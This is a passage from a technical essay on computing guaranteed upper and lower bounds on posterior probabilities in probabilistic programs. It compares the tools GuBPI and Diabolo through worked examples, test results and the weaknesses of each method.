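The other remedy is to divide E into pieces and use the largest likelihood in each piece. A theory with a perfect fit and a tiny prior weight then affects only the bound for its own piece. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, the true posterior probability of a bias above 0.9 is 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴. The upper bound is 5.3 × 10⁻²³ with one piece, 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴ with ten equal pieces, and 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ with a hundred.

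Beutner and colleagues automate this for probabilistic programs. Such a program describes a model by making random choices and keeping a weight, which it multiplies by the likelihood of each observation. Their tool, GuBPI, treats every random choice as a number between 0 and 1 and divides the space of all choices into boxes, each of which specifies a range for every number. It then runs the program on these ranges instead of on single numbers. For each box, this gives one range that is guaranteed to contain the program's result and another that is guaranteed to contain its weight.

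The upper sum for E adds up volume times largest weight over all boxes whose result might lie in E. The lower sum for the complement adds up volume times smallest weight over the boxes whose result certainly lies outside E. The boxes must cover all possible choices for the upper sum and must not overlap for the lower one. Then

π(E) ≤ upper(E) / (upper(E) + lower(not E)).

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, and Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the exact posterior under some conditions. One condition limits how often a program may reuse a random number. For example, if s lies between 0 and 1, arithmetic on ranges computes s − s as a range from −1 to 1 instead of exactly 0. Smaller boxes never quite remove this kind of error.

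For loops that might run forever, GuBPI follows the program to a fixed depth and replaces the rest with crude bounds on the result and the weight. An earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues examined runs with total probability 1 − c and added c to its bound to cover the rest. Bounding the weight matters once a program conditions on data, because the unexplored runs may then have unlimited weight, in which case c does not limit their share of the posterior. PSI, which computes exact answers, takes some of its examples with the loops cut off at a fixed depth. In one of them the cutoff produces a false spike at ten iterations, and any harm that takes longer would get probability zero.

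In one difficult test, a pedestrian is lost on a long road, up to 3 km from home. They repeatedly walk a random distance of up to 1 km in either direction until they reach home, when a step counter shows a total of about 1.1 km. The task is to infer where they started. Two standard methods, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out the Hamiltonian result. Simulation-based calibration was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and a proper run would have taken over 300 hours. The fault appears to lie in the software package Pyro, which seems to assume that every run makes the same number of random choices.

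GuBPI's main weakness is that it scales poorly with dimension. Splitting each of ten random numbers into 100 ranges produces 10²⁰ boxes. For a mixture of two clusters, where Markov chains usually find only one, computing the bounds took 39 seconds in one dimension and four hours in two. The bounds on individual probabilities are also too coarse for a small threshold. Most of the published intervals are about 10⁻⁴ wide, and the lowest upper bound is 10⁻⁴.

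### Bounds for programs with loops

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) comes much closer to bounding the probabilities that matter for safety, but for a narrower class of programs. The variables in these programs are whole numbers, and a run is discarded if any observation fails.

Their simpler method follows every loop for a fixed number of rounds and calculates the probability of each way the program can have finished. Let a be the probability that it has finished in E, f the probability that an observation has ruled out the run, and r the probability that it is still running. In the worst case, all the unfinished runs end in E when we bound the numerator, and all of them fail an observation when we bound the evidence. Hence

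π(E) ≤ (a + r) / (1 − f − r).

A puzzle illustrates this: someone throws a die until it shows a six, and we learn that every throw was even. At the third level of unrolling, r is 1/9, and the upper bound on the probability of a single throw is 5/4, which is useless because it exceeds 1. Each further level divides r by three. The event E of more than 13 throws has a true posterior probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. At level 16, the upper bound on its probability falls to 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, which certifies that E has probability below 10⁻⁶.

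The error r is additive, like a TV error, but the program computes it exactly, and running more rounds can make it as small as necessary. The number of rounds needed depends on the loop. For a random walk that is equally likely to step left or right and stops when it reaches a given point, r shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Reducing r to 10⁻⁶ would take more than 10¹¹ rounds.

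The second method bounds all the remaining rounds at once. Let μ be the distribution of the program's state when it enters the loop. Suppose we can find a measure ν that is at least μ for every state, and that one round of the loop turns ν into at most c·ν for some c below 1. The total over all rounds is then at most ν · (1 + c + c² + …) = ν/(1 − c), and restricting this to the states where the loop stops gives an upper bound on the output. Zaiser and colleagues look for a ν that eventually falls geometrically as the variables grow, so the bound shrinks for events further out instead of staying at a fixed r.

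Their tool, Diabolo, found such a bound for 37 of 43 test programs, in at most three seconds each. For five of the others no bound of this shape exists, and at least three of those have an infinite expected running time. Diabolo also bounds averages, and these results show how much the quality varies:

| Program | True average | Proved bounds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die puzzle, number of throws | 1.5 | 1.499 to 1.501 | 0.15 s |
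| Collecting five different coupons | 11.41 | 11.41 to 11.56 | 48 s |
| Biased random walk, one dimension | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 | 1.5 s |
| Biased random walk, three dimensions | unknown | 9.4 to 685,000 | 290 s |
| Message retransmission protocol | 4.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.49 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 s |

The last row is the most relevant to a verifier. The variable is a non-negative whole number, so the probability that it differs from zero is at most its average. Diabolo therefore proves in under a second that this probability, given the observations, is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Establishing the same bound by sampling would take about two billion draws.

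The method does not support continuous variables, and its language cannot directly express multiplication or some common distributions. It also does not preserve the dependence between variables once they are large. In one example, two counters always end at zero, but Diabolo can only prove that large values become less likely at a geometric rate. Among methods that allow continuous variables, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that theirs runs up to 15 times faster than GuBPI. On the die puzzle, Diabolo's simpler method is about 200,000 times faster than GuBPI.

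A guaranteed bound also depends on the correctness of the program that computes it. On several queries without conditioning, GuBPI's intervals don't overlap with those of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' tool, so at least one tool is wrong. Beutner and colleagues simulated a million samples for the cases they highlight, and the results agreed with GuBPI. Diabolo lowers the risk of a false bound by searching for ν with ordinary numerical software and then checking with exact fractions that ν meets every condition. A rounding error in the search can therefore make Diabolo miss a bound but not accept a false one.
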